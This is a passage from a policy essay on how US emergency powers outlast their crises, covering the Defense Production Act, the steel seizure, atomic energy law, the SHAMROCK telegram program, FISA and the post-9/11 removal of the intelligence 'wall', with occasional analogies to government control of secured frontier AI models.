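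The section mattered again in early 1933, when depositors were emptying the banks and many governors had already closed those in their states. President Herbert Hoover's attorney general doubted that the old law still applied, and Hoover would not use it without the agreement of President-elect Franklin Roosevelt, which he did not get. Roosevelt took office on 4 March and invoked the section on 6 March to close every bank in the country. On 9 March, Congress approved the closure and rewrote the section in a single day. The new text covered any national emergency the president declared, as well as war, and no longer excluded domestic transactions.

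Presidents then used Section 5(b) for many purposes. In April 1933 Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in most of their gold, and private ownership remained illegal until the end of 1974. In August 1941, before the country was at war, he used the section to restrict installment loans. Lyndon Johnson used it in 1968 to limit American companies' investments abroad, citing an emergency that Truman had declared over Korea in 1950. In 1977 Congress confined the section to wartime again and moved peacetime emergency powers to a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But Congress allowed restrictions already in force to continue, and the trade embargo on Cuba still rests on Section 5(b).

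Congress removed the limit to wartime in 1933 and restored it 44 years later, with exceptions and a substitute statute. Few cases fit the weak version of the ratchet thesis so well. Still, the 1917 law may have made little difference to the bank closure. Congress was able to rewrite the section in a day and would probably have given Roosevelt the power anyway, so the old text saved him a few days and let him act before anyone voted. Johnson's 1968 order is better evidence that the statute made a difference, because nothing suggests that Congress was about to pass controls on foreign investment, and Johnson did not need to ask it for them.

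### The Defense Production Act

Most of the government's powers from the Second World War were gone when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Truman asked Congress for many of them back, and in September it passed the Defense Production Act. Six of the act's seven titles let the president prioritize orders, requisition property, finance new factories, control prices and wages, help settle labor disputes, and restrict consumer and housing loans. The seventh contained general provisions. Price and wage controls ended in early 1953, and Congress let the titles on requisition, prices and wages, labor disputes, and credit lapse that year.

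The other three titles are still in use. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract and put it ahead of its other customers' work. It also lets the president control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, but only after finding that the material is scarce and that defense needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption. Title III lets the president use loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies to get companies to expand production. Title VII defines terms, lets the government collect information from companies, and sets rules under which competitors may make agreements with each other at the government's request.

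All three titles of the Defense Production Act could apply to a secured AI model. Title III could help pay for a hardened data center, and the rules on agreements could let rival laboratories plan their defenses together. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the act's information power to make developers of the largest models report how they protected their weights. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Of the three titles, the government would most likely use Title I against a company's limits on use, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

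The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense has widened a great deal since 1950. It now includes energy, space, homeland security and the restoration of critical infrastructure. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* dates the spread to the energy shocks of the 1970s, followed by research on new technologies in the 1980s. Both Trump and Biden used the act against Covid-19, and Biden also used it for clean energy. In April 2026 Trump applied it to coal, natural gas and the electricity grid. In October the administration offered refineries up to $150 million, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The same month, Trump declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defense, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act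 to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that a tool for wartime mobilization has become a general means of subsidizing favored industries. The description is hard to dispute, but presidents had Congress's consent for this function creep. Congress rewrote the act's definition of "national defense", and it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

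### Seventy-six years of renewals

The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date from the start. Supporters of expiry dates hope they will lead Congress to review a law and end the parts it no longer needs. Congress has done that once with this act, in 1953. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

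The longer lapse covered the whole of the Gulf War, but the government could still issue compulsory orders. President George H. W. Bush delegated similar powers under other laws, including a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is mainly about the draft. A sunset on one statute does little to limit the government if an older statute grants much the same powers.

Renewal bills can also carry new powers. The bill that extended the Defense Production Act in August 1970 included a separate law authorizing controls on prices and wages. Richard Nixon had not asked for it, but a year later he used it to freeze both across the country, and some controls lasted until 1974. Congress seems to have become more cautious since then. Four sections of the Defense Production Act never expire, and one of them forbids using the act to control prices or wages unless Congress first agrees by joint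 resolution.

In late 2026 the Defense Production Act is in force through short extensions. After the 2025 lapse, Congress renewed it to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. The stopgap funding text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to 11 December. The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it in early September. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that senators expect another stopgap, lasting until February or March. Congress could easily use that bill to extend the act again.

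Congress is also considering a longer renewal. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would extend the act to September 2031. It might narrow the conditions for using Title I, but it would also raise the cap on unspent money in the act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion and add public health events to the definition of national defense. The unanimous vote suggests that Congress is now debating the act's terms and hardly debating whether to keep it.

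### The steel seizure of 1952

Truman met a firmer limit during the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, hours before a steel strike, he ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. He said a stoppage would endanger the troops. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf.

The companies went to court that night. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's permission and weakest when acting against its will. In 1941, as Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant. The government's lawyers quoted that defense in support of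 Truman, but Jackson was not persuaded.

Truman returned the mills at once. The workers struck for 53 days, and the war went on. The limit on presidential power counts as one that lasted, although the president ignored it for eight weeks. This limit had several advantages that a firewall around an AI model might lack. The seizure was public, the owners had money and a clear right to sue, and Congress had already considered the question. Korea was also a limited war under an unpopular president, and the Court might have been less willing to rule against the president in 1942.

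*Youngstown* left Congress free to grant any of the powers the ruling had denied Truman. If a president needs a statute to act against a company, an old one with broad wording becomes more valuable, so the ruling had the awkward side effect of giving later administrations a reason to search existing law for powers Congress had already granted.

### Atomic energy

Atomic energy is the closest precedent for a technology that the state wanted both to protect and to use. The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent about $2 billion, mostly on plants that the government owned and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran under contract. The government also owned the material the plants made. After the war, Congress turned this arrangement into ordinary law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable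 material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also banned patents on atomic weapons and made information about weapons and their fuel secret by default, regardless of who discovered it.

A 1954 act let companies own and operate reactors under license, but the government kept title to the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 Congress allowed them to own the fuel too. The government went on enriching uranium, the step that makes it usable in most reactors, until it sold that business in 1998. It has kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the secrecy rule still applies to private research.

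There had been no nuclear industry before the war, so when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, there were no former owners to return it to. Congress was restoring the general rule that a company may own what it develops, which the government had suspended for nuclear technology in 1942, and it did so for electricity but not for bombs. The danger had not passed, since the Cold War was at its height, but the monopoly had lost much of its value for civilian purposes. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, other countries were building reactors, and American manufacturers wanted the business, so keeping the monopoly meant falling behind. Frontier AI already has private owners and foreign competitors, which makes a complete state monopoly harder to create.

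The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall, in *The Nuclear Ratchet* (2025), extend Higgs's model to explain why the atomic state lasted. They argue that one crisis can compound another. Fear of a German bomb started the program, and fear of a nuclear Soviet Union enlarged it. They also give ideology a large role, using it to explain why no president has used the bomb since 1945 and why the arsenal began to shrink in the mid-1960s.

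Compounding explains the growth of the arsenal better than it explains the legal monopoly. Congress passed the 1946 act three years before the first Soviet test, when the United States was the only country with a bomb. News that February of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened the case for secrecy, so fear of theft may have mattered more than any enemy weapon. Later reductions cut the stockpile by almost 90 percent from its peak of about 31,000 warheads, but the government still has the exclusive right to make them.

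The 1946 act also contained something like a firewall. The civilian commission held the bombs, and the armed forces could receive them only on the president's order. Military leaders disliked this from the beginning. In April 1951, with the war in Korea going badly, Truman released nine bombs to the Air Force. The transfers continued after the 1953 armistice, and by the late 1960s the military held essentially all finished weapons. Each transfer was lawful under the act, but officials kept using the exception after the emergency ended, so the limit weakened and eventually stopped having any effect.

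From the early 1960s the government fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons, beginning with those in Europe, so that the soldiers who held a weapon could not set it off without a code from higher up. The locks partly replaced the earlier arrangement by again separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it, without depending on who guarded the building.

### Daily controls and dormant statutes

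In these cases, the government mostly ended the controls that people met every day but kept the statutes that almost nobody noticed. Shoppers who could not find meat in October 1946 knew whom to blame and could vote three weeks later. The public paid little attention to Section 5(b) in the 1920s, so repealing it would have taken effort and won no votes, and a future president might find it useful.

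The rule has exceptions. Wage deductions and the draft affected millions of people and lasted anyway, probably because the Cold War gave the government a continuing use for the money and the men. Four titles of the Defense Production Act ended although they were statutes, but these included the price and wage controls that voters had learned to dislike. Expiry dates helped end powers mainly where somebody already wanted them to end. Opponents of price control won in 1946 by refusing a strong renewal when the controls were due to expire, but Congress has extended the Defense Production Act, which few voters have any reason to think about, more than fifty times.

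## Secret collection of telegrams, 1945 to 1975, and the limits of 1978

Most of the wartime controls that Americans could see were gone within two years of the end of the Second World War. But in August 1945 the Army was already arranging to keep its access to international telegrams, which hardly anyone knew about. Wartime censorship laws had let military censors see every international telegram, and the censors passed copies of useful foreign ones to military intelligence. That access should have ended with the war, but three private telegraph companies kept supplying copies until the 1970s, in a program codenamed SHAMROCK.

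Most of the public evidence comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes SHAMROCK as probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans.

### The limit, and how the Army got around it

Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a telegram to disclose its contents, with a few exceptions such as a "demand of other lawful authority". Before 1945, no court had read that phrase to mean anything other than some form of official process. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, also protected private papers.

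The Army had faced the same problem after the First World War. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency* recounts that Army codebreakers lost their access to telegrams when censorship ended. One of them, Herbert Yardley, persuaded the State and War Departments to pay for a secret peacetime office, later known as the Black Chamber. By Yardley's account, the heads of two telegraph companies agreed to supply it with coded messages, and it solved more than 45,000 of them. Henry Stimson closed the office in 1929, when he became secretary of state and found out about it, but he was secretary of war when the Army revived the practice in 1945.

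On 18 August 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army sent two representatives to New York. An official at ITT refused to help. A vice president of Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that refused. ITT's president gave in, provided that the attorney general found the plan legal, and RCA's president also wanted to hear from the attorney general first. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part, but ITT and Western Union began by 1 September and RCA by 9 October. The Church Committee found no document in which the attorney general, Tom Clark, approved the plan.

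The companies kept asking for protection. In December 1947 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA on President Truman's behalf that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 Forrestal's office asked Congress to amend Section 605 so that agencies chosen by the president could obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative did not want a public debate, and the bill went no further. The next secretary of defense repeated the assurances in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked for more.

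The failed amendment helps answer Posner and Vermeule's objection that a government might have acquired a power even without the crisis. Officials asked Congress for the power in peacetime and gave up when they might have had to argue for it in public. They could drop the request because they still had the access left over from the war. Still, the committee approved the bill, and Congress might have passed it if Forrestal had pressed. Even then, the law would have covered only foreign governments' messages.

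### How the copies reached the government

Each company gave the government access to its messages in a different way. RCA gave the Army an office near its New York transmission room and let it sort through punched paper tapes of all the company's international messages. An RCA executive had rejected a proposal that employees pick out the foreign messages, because he did not want them involved. ITT let the government photograph its messages on microfilm. Western Union's own employees filmed selected foreign traffic, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. The NSA took over the program when Truman created the agency in 1952.

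In the early 1960s RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape, and ITT soon followed. Couriers took the reels from New York to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland to be copied and returned them the same day. In 1966 the agency asked the CIA to help find somewhere closer. The CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, and the NSA copied the reels there.

The new tapes also made the messages far easier to search. Analysts had sorted miles of paper by hand, and several witnesses told the Church Committee that the volume probably kept the analysts from selecting messages by content. From 1964 a computer could check RCA's telegrams against a list of names. The government's access had not changed, and nobody had to approve a new power.

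Nobody knows how many telegrams the government read in all. The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month in the last two or three years of the program. The House committee estimated that about 24 million telegrams a year entered, left or crossed the country in the late 1970s, so analysts may have read roughly one in thirteen.

### From foreign governments to Americans

According to the NSA, SHAMROCK's original purpose was to obtain coded telegrams from certain foreign targets. The agency also kept watch lists of words and names, which it used to pick messages out of everything it intercepted, including the telegrams. In the early 1960s other agencies began adding a few Americans to these lists. The FBI was interested in people and companies that dealt with Cuba, and the Secret Service in possible threats to the president.

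The lists grew after October 1967, when the Army asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing American peace and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented. Over the next six years, about 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list. The FBI supplied about 950 of them. The lists peaked in early 1973 at 600 Americans. A separate list of suspected drug traffickers eventually included 450 Americans.

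In 1969 the NSA gave the program its own codename, MINARET, and stopped putting the agency's name on the reports. It also let analysts report on Americans whose activities might lead to civil disturbances, whether or not a foreign government was involved. A directive from the head of the CIA excluded private messages between Americans, but by the NSA's own estimate such messages produced about a tenth of its reports.

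The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters. Most of the messages were personal or concerned rallies that were already public knowledge. The NSA's director, General Lew Allen, told the committee that the agency's work had prevented a major terrorist act in the United States and stopped some large drug shipments. Even if Allen was right, those results would justify watching suspected terrorists and smugglers but would do little to justify reading an antiwar activist's messages.

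### Why it lasted thirty years

Very few people were in a position to object to SHAMROCK. Many NSA employees knew that it existed, but only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it. One man held the manager's job from 1952 to 1970 and another from 1970 to 1975. Louis Tordella, the deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known about the program. Snider (1999), the committee lawyer who investigated it, reports in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that Tordella sometimes heard nothing about it for years.

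The companies received no payment for the program, but it also required little expense or work. The executives who inherited the arrangement assumed that somebody had once checked it, and none of them asked whether the NSA was reading their American customers' telegrams. Tordella insisted to Snider that they were patriots who had trusted the agency to look only for foreign intelligence. Snider replied that they must have known they were giving the government the means to look for anything. A developer that lets an agency run its AI model on government machines would be in a similar position.

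The companies could probably have stopped at any time. After Western Union sold its international business in 1963, managers at the new firm twice discovered the copying and questioned it. They ended it in 1972, and nothing suggests that the government punished them.

Finally, no statute governed the NSA. Its general counsel argued that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when the agency intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. The CIA, however, had a statute that barred it from police work. In late 1972 the CIA began helping the NSA listen for drug dealers on telephone links to South America. Within months the CIA's general counsel concluded that this was law enforcement, so the CIA withdrew. The NSA continued until June 1973, when it stopped because of its own doubts about doing police work.

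### How the collection ended

The courts did more than the press to end the watch lists. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Keith* case that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. Judges were also beginning to make prosecutors disclose any electronic surveillance of defendants. In August 1973 the NSA had to tell the Justice Department that it had intercepted messages involving the defendants in a criminal case. The government dropped the case to avoid revealing how the NSA had intercepted them.

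On 1 October Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the lists were legally questionable, and the agency ended them that autumn. At least two other attorneys general and two secretaries of defense had apparently known that the NSA was monitoring Americans, but none had stopped it. The threat of disclosure in court seems to have mattered more than these officials' knowledge. But the decision was administrative, and the Church Committee warned that a new order could restart the lists at any time.

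Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the program no longer produced much and had become more likely to leak. An NSA briefer told Snider that the Senate investigation was "not really" the reason. But Tordella had briefed Schlesinger in 1973, and Schlesinger let the program run for almost two more years, until the month the committee first asked about it.

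Snider and a colleague had found nothing after months of investigation, including conversations with retired NSA employees. In May 1975, the committee received about 800 pages in which CIA employees recalled past abuses. Schlesinger had ordered these accounts when he ran the CIA. Two passages mentioned the NSA, and one described the office in New York. The NSA stalled until August, when *The New York Times* reported that it was listening to Americans' international communications. Snider suspects that someone on the committee's staff leaked the story. In September, Tordella agreed to talk and spent several hours explaining the program.

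President Gerald Ford telephoned senators to ask them not to publish, and Attorney General Edward Levi appealed to the committee in person. The committee voted to reject their requests, largely on party lines, and on 6 November Church read out the report, including the companies' names. A House subcommittee under Bella Abzug had meanwhile approached the companies directly. Ford forbade government witnesses to cooperate and asked Western Union International to respect his claim of executive privilege, but the company gave the subcommittee its list of NSA targets.

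The discovery involved a lot of luck. Without the two passages, Snider might have found nothing before the committee closed. But by 1975 the secret would probably have come out some other way. A New York newspaper had reported on the copying of telegrams in July, the House had started its own investigation, and criminal cases had already brought the watch lists to the Justice Department's attention. These routes were not fully independent, since the Watergate scandal had made judges, reporters and Congress more willing to question claims of national security. In 1955 the same two passages might have led nowhere. Historians can study only the programs that somebody exposed, so SHAMROCK can't show how often exposure fails.

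### What the 1978 law required

Congress was slow to pass a law after the exposure. Members had introduced surveillance bills since 1973, but none reached a vote in either chamber until 1978, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (1980), a law review note. President Jimmy Carter signed the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA) on 25 October that year.

The act set up a court of seven federal judges, which meets in secret. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally needs an order from one of them. The attorney general must approve the application, and a senior official must certify that the purpose is to obtain foreign intelligence. That wording later helped to separate intelligence officers from prosecutors. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses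 the telephone line or other facility to be tapped. Foreign powers include governments and international terrorist groups.

An American counts as an agent only if there is evidence of something like knowingly spying, or preparing sabotage or terrorism, for a foreign power. The judge may not base that finding only on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech. The FBI could therefore no longer have the NSA select an antiwar organizer's telegrams because of what the organizer said at rallies. It would need facts suggesting that the organizer was working for, say, North Vietnam. The House Intelligence Committee explained in its *Implementation of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* that the requirement also applied when the NSA searched unprocessed messages it had already collected.

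Congress allowed wiretaps without a court order in emergencies, but only for short periods. The attorney general could approve a wiretap at once if the government applied to a judge within 24 hours. After a declaration of war, the president could authorize wiretaps without court orders for fifteen days. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so no president has been able to use that exception.

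An official who deliberately broke the rules faced up to five years in prison, and victims could sue for damages. The act also addressed the telegraph companies' worry from 1945. A company could help the government if it had a court order or a written certification that the law did not require one. A vague assurance from a cabinet secretary was no longer enough. Nobody could sue a company for complying with the order or certification, and the government had to pay for the help.

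### What it left out

FISA covered much less than the NSA could intercept. Kris (2007), in *Modernizing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, explains that Congress knew the agency could still collect international messages in bulk, including those of Americans, by picking up radio signals to and from satellites or tapping cables in foreign countries and international waters. It needed a court order only if it was targeting a particular, known American inside the United States. Kris estimates that satellites carried between half and two-thirds of transoceanic communications at the time. Congress meant to fill the gap with later laws but never passed them. The act also did not cover surveillance of Americans abroad or physical searches.

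The NSA no longer needed a courier to collect Americans' international communications. In a report written before FISA, the House Committee on Government Operations presumed that the agency was intercepting more of them than SHAMROCK had ever supplied.

FISA also granted the government power. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1984) notes that Congress had never before authorized wiretapping for intelligence purposes by statute. The government filed 199 applications in 1979, according to Kris. The practice already existed, and officials now had to give a judge their reasons, though a critic could say that Congress had made a doubtful practice respectable.

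### A late and partial restoration

The events of 1945 to 1975 support the ratchet thesis. Section 605 remained in force, but the companies and the government ignored it for international telegrams. The use of the telegrams then spread from foreign codes to American protesters. Defenders of the program could argue that the power had not outlived its emergency, because the Cold War was a crisis too. That argument might justify reading Soviet telegrams, but it is weaker for the protesters' telegrams, because the Army's suspicion that foreigners were behind the protests turned out to have little basis.

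The years after 1975 count against the strong version of the thesis. Congress restored the limit for Americans inside the country and made it stricter than before, while the Cold War danger that officials cited was still present. The new limit seems to have held until the fall of 2001, when the NSA, according to Kris, began intercepting some international communications without obeying FISA.

The weak version fits better, since the restoration took more than thirty years and did not cover bulk collection. It may also have come when the NSA had least to lose, because by 1975 the agency could intercept much of the same traffic over the air and needed the telegrams less than it had in 1950.

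## The wall between intelligence and criminal investigation, removed after 9/11

FISA required a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of each wiretap was to obtain foreign intelligence. Judges and Justice Department lawyers gradually interpreted that phrase to create a barrier, which people in the department called the wall. The FBI could use a FISA wiretap to follow spies and terrorists, but prosecutors could not direct its use to build a criminal case. The wall is the closest historical match to a firewall around an AI model, because it allowed the government access for one purpose and restricted how it could use that access for another. Congress and a court removed the wall within about fourteen months of the September 11, 2001 attacks, and nobody has rebuilt it.

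### How courts read the purpose rule

Prosecutors had good reasons to prefer a FISA wiretap to an ordinary one.

| | Criminal wiretap | FISA wiretap of an American |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge must find | Probable cause that someone is involved in a particular crime and that the tap will pick up communications about it | Probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power and uses the line |
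| Length of an order | Up to 30 days | Up to 90 days |
| Notice to the target | After the order expires | Only if the government uses the results in a trial or similar proceeding |
| Defendant's access to the application | Generally yes | Usually none, if the attorney general says disclosure would harm national security |

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re Sealed Case* (2002) traces the rule against using FISA mainly for prosecutions to *United States v. Truong* (1980). That case concerned wiretaps that the government had placed without a warrant before FISA existed. A federal appeals court excused the lack of a warrant only while the surveillance was "primarily" for foreign intelligence. Once prosecutors had taken the lead, the government could not use what it recorded. Other appeals courts then applied a similar test to FISA. In 1991 the federal appeals court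 in Boston held that criminal investigation "cannot be the primary purpose" of a FISA wiretap. The one in San Francisco had declined to make such a fine distinction in 1988, because terrorism is by definition a crime.

In the FISA cases that the Court of Review discussed, judges let prosecutors use the evidence. The Justice Department was therefore guarding against a ruling it had not yet faced under FISA. Its caution was still understandable, because a judge who threw out the wiretaps in a terrorism trial could have ruined the prosecution's case.

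The line between intelligence and criminal investigation was also hard to draw. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) observed that most of what the FBI intercepted was both intelligence and evidence of a crime, and that the label depended mainly on who was using it. An agency that guards an AI model would have the same difficulty, because a log of queries that can expose an intruder also records what ordinary customers asked.

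### What the 1995 procedures required

In 1994 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames pleaded guilty to spying for Moscow. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors heavily during the investigation, which worried Richard Scruggs, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review. That office presented the government's wiretap applications to the surveillance court. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, describes how Scruggs tried to require his office's approval for contacts between intelligence agents and prosecutors.

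The department issued two sets of rules in 1995. In March, *Instructions on Separation of Certain Foreign Counterintelligence and Criminal Investigations* (Gorelick, 1995) separated the intelligence and criminal sides of a few terrorism investigations in New York. Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general, acknowledged that these rules "go beyond what is legally required". She wanted to avoid any appearance that the FBI was using FISA to escape the safeguards of a criminal case.

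Attorney General Janet Reno issued general rules in July. *Procedures for Contacts Between the FBI and the Criminal Division* (Reno, 1995) required the FBI to notify Justice Department prosecutors when an intelligence investigation found facts that "reasonably indicate" a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could then advise the FBI on keeping a prosecution possible, such as how to handle an informant whom a trial might expose. They could not instruct the FBI on running, continuing or expanding a FISA wiretap. Both sides had to avoid even the appearance that prosecutors were directing the investigation. The FBI logged every contact, and Scruggs's office reported the contacts to the surveillance court when asking to renew a wiretap.

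Reno's procedures required agents to share information with prosecutors and restricted only the advice that prosecutors could give in return. They did not apply to anything the CIA or the NSA had collected, limit what FBI agents could tell each other, or make Scruggs's office the gatekeeper. Mary Jo White, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, still thought them too restrictive and told Reno that the best way to fight terrorism was "with as few labels and walls as possible".

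### Stricter in practice than on paper

FBI agents still asked the intelligence policy office for permission to contact prosecutors, and the office usually advised against it. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much contact could be a "career stopper". In October 1997 the head of a departmental working group concluded that both the FBI and the office were ignoring Reno's procedures. The group considered asking Reno to reissue them but decided that would not help.

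The incentives explain much of this. Agents rarely got into trouble for sharing too little, but they might lose a wiretap or a promotion for sharing too much. The office could also refuse to take an application to court, which gave its few dozen lawyers a lot of influence over the FBI. According to Grewe, they saw themselves mainly as officers of the court and only secondarily as the FBI's advocates. Reno twice rejected proposals to loosen the rules in 2000 because she wanted everyone to agree and the office did not agree.

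New restrictions also appeared outside the procedures. In December 1999, when officials feared attacks around the millennium, the FBI sought FISA wiretaps on people linked to Osama bin Laden, whom a grand jury had already indicted. The surveillance court approved them on condition that nobody passed the results to the criminal investigators without its permission. That month Reno also approved wiretaps on three people overseas, based on leads from FISA surveillance. She required the NSA to mark the resulting reports so that criminal investigators could not see them without approval. The NSA found it too difficult to tell which reports needed the marking, so it marked all its reports on bin Laden. In November 2000 it extended similar markings to all its reports on terrorism.

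### The violations of 2000 and 2001

Many agents shared less than the rules required, but others broke the court's orders by sharing too much. In a typical case with a wall, someone outside the criminal investigation, often the chief lawyer of an FBI field office, read the raw intercepts and passed on only what might be evidence. In the biggest terrorism cases, the court decided what could go to prosecutors.

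In March 2000 the government began telling the surveillance court that FISA material had reached criminal investigators and prosecutors in New York without permission in four or five cases. In September it admitted errors in about 75 applications related to major terrorist attacks. Some affidavits had concealed unauthorized sharing. In one certification, the FBI director had wrongly stated that the target was not under criminal investigation. In March 2001 the government reported another series of false statements. It had described a wall between an intelligence squad and a criminal squad, but all the agents were on the same squad, and the supervisor of both investigations did all the screening.

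The court barred one FBI agent from submitting affidavits. It also made everyone who received certain FISA material sign a statement saying they understood the limits on sharing it. One FBI supervisor called the form a "contempt letter", and agents became even more reluctant to talk to each other. The leaks therefore made the wall stricter for people who were trying to obey it.

It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. The surveillance court said in 2002 that it had still received no explanation for the false statements, while the Court of Review thought confusion about the procedures might have caused them. The wall had already been breached well before September 2001. The surveillance court knew about the violations only because the government reported them, and by then some of the affidavits had gone uncorrected for more than a year.

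### The search for two hijackers

The most damaging charge against the wall concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. The NSA and the CIA had followed Mihdhar's trip to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. On 11 June 2001, an FBI analyst showed photographs from that meeting to New York agents who were investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken. The analyst had read NSA reports that would have interested them, but she did not share their contents because the reports carried the restrictive markings. A CIA analyst in the room knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, but nobody asked him about it and he did not mention it.

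Mihdhar flew to New York on 4 July. When the FBI learned in late August that he had entered the country, one of the *Cole* investigators wanted to join the search. The same FBI analyst told him that the wall excluded him because he was a criminal investigator. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The FBI assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and gave him thirty days to begin.

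The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The investigator could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the NSA had already agreed to let the investigator see its information. The Commission thought that, with luck, a larger and different effort might have found the two men, who were using their real names, and that detaining them might have derailed the plot.

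Grewe shows that the 1995 documents did not cause these failures, although Reno's successor, John Ashcroft, told the Commission that they had. Gorelick's memo covered two cases that no longer existed, and Reno's procedures did not apply to NSA reports or to conversations between FBI agents. The main obstacles in the Mihdhar case were markings that the NSA had applied for convenience and a rule that the analyst wrongly believed existed.

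The Federation of American Scientists took Grewe's study to imply that changing the law might not be the solution if the law had not been the problem. That is only partly right, because people had become so cautious out of fear of what judges would do under the primary purpose test. Five weeks before the attacks, the deputy attorney general reaffirmed Reno's procedures in Thompson (2001), *Intelligence Sharing*, and told the FBI to report evidence of any federal felony to prosecutors immediately. Grewe doubts that this could have made much difference while the court's own restrictions remained.

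### How the wall came down

After the attacks, the Bush administration asked Congress to change "the purpose" in FISA to "a purpose". Congress settled on "a significant purpose" in Section 218 of the Patriot Act, which became law in October 2001. Another section allowed intelligence officers to consult and coordinate with law enforcement officers. Senator Patrick Leahy called the new wording "very problematic" but voted for the bill and left it to the courts to set limits. Russ Feingold cast the only Senate vote against the bill.

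The surveillance court tried to keep part of the wall. In November 2001 it formally applied Reno's procedures to all its cases for the first time. In March 2002 Ashcroft replaced them with rules that let prosecutors advise the FBI on when to start, extend or expand FISA wiretaps. On 17 May all seven of the court's judges accepted most of the new information sharing but rejected the prosecutors' advisory role. They also required the FBI and prosecutors to invite the intelligence policy office to their meetings.

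The judges relied on FISA's requirement that the government limit how much information about Americans it collects, keeps and passes on, rather than on the purpose rule. They argued that if prosecutors directed the wiretaps, prosecutors would use FISA when they lacked the evidence for a criminal wiretap, and "coordination becomes subordination" to the needs of a trial.

The government appealed, for the first time in the court's history. It was the only party, although the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) filed briefs against it. The three-judge Court of Review reversed the decision on 18 November 2002.

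The judges held that FISA had never required the wall. Its definition of foreign intelligence includes evidence of spying and terrorism, and imprisoning a spy is one way to stop the spying. In their view, courts and the Justice Department had been misreading the law since the 1980s. But they conceded that by requiring a "significant" intelligence purpose in the Patriot Act, Congress had implied that prosecution was a different purpose. The Act thus weakened the distinction between the two purposes but also wrote it into the statute.

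The new test was easy to pass because the government needed only "a realistic option of dealing with the agent other than through criminal prosecution". It still could not use FISA solely to punish past crimes, or to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to foreign threats. A bank robbery that paid for a terrorist's bomb would count as related. But judges had to assess the government's purpose from what senior officials certified, without asking who had started the investigation. That makes the remaining limits hard to enforce, because an official can nearly always name some use for the information besides a trial.

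The Court of Review also found the amended law reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, though it admitted that the question had "no definitive jurisprudential answer". Donohue (2021) attributes the wall's removal to the new wording, the coordination clause and this ruling together. The wording alone might not have been enough, since the surveillance court had kept part of the wall for a year after Congress changed the law.

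### The sunset and the later challenges

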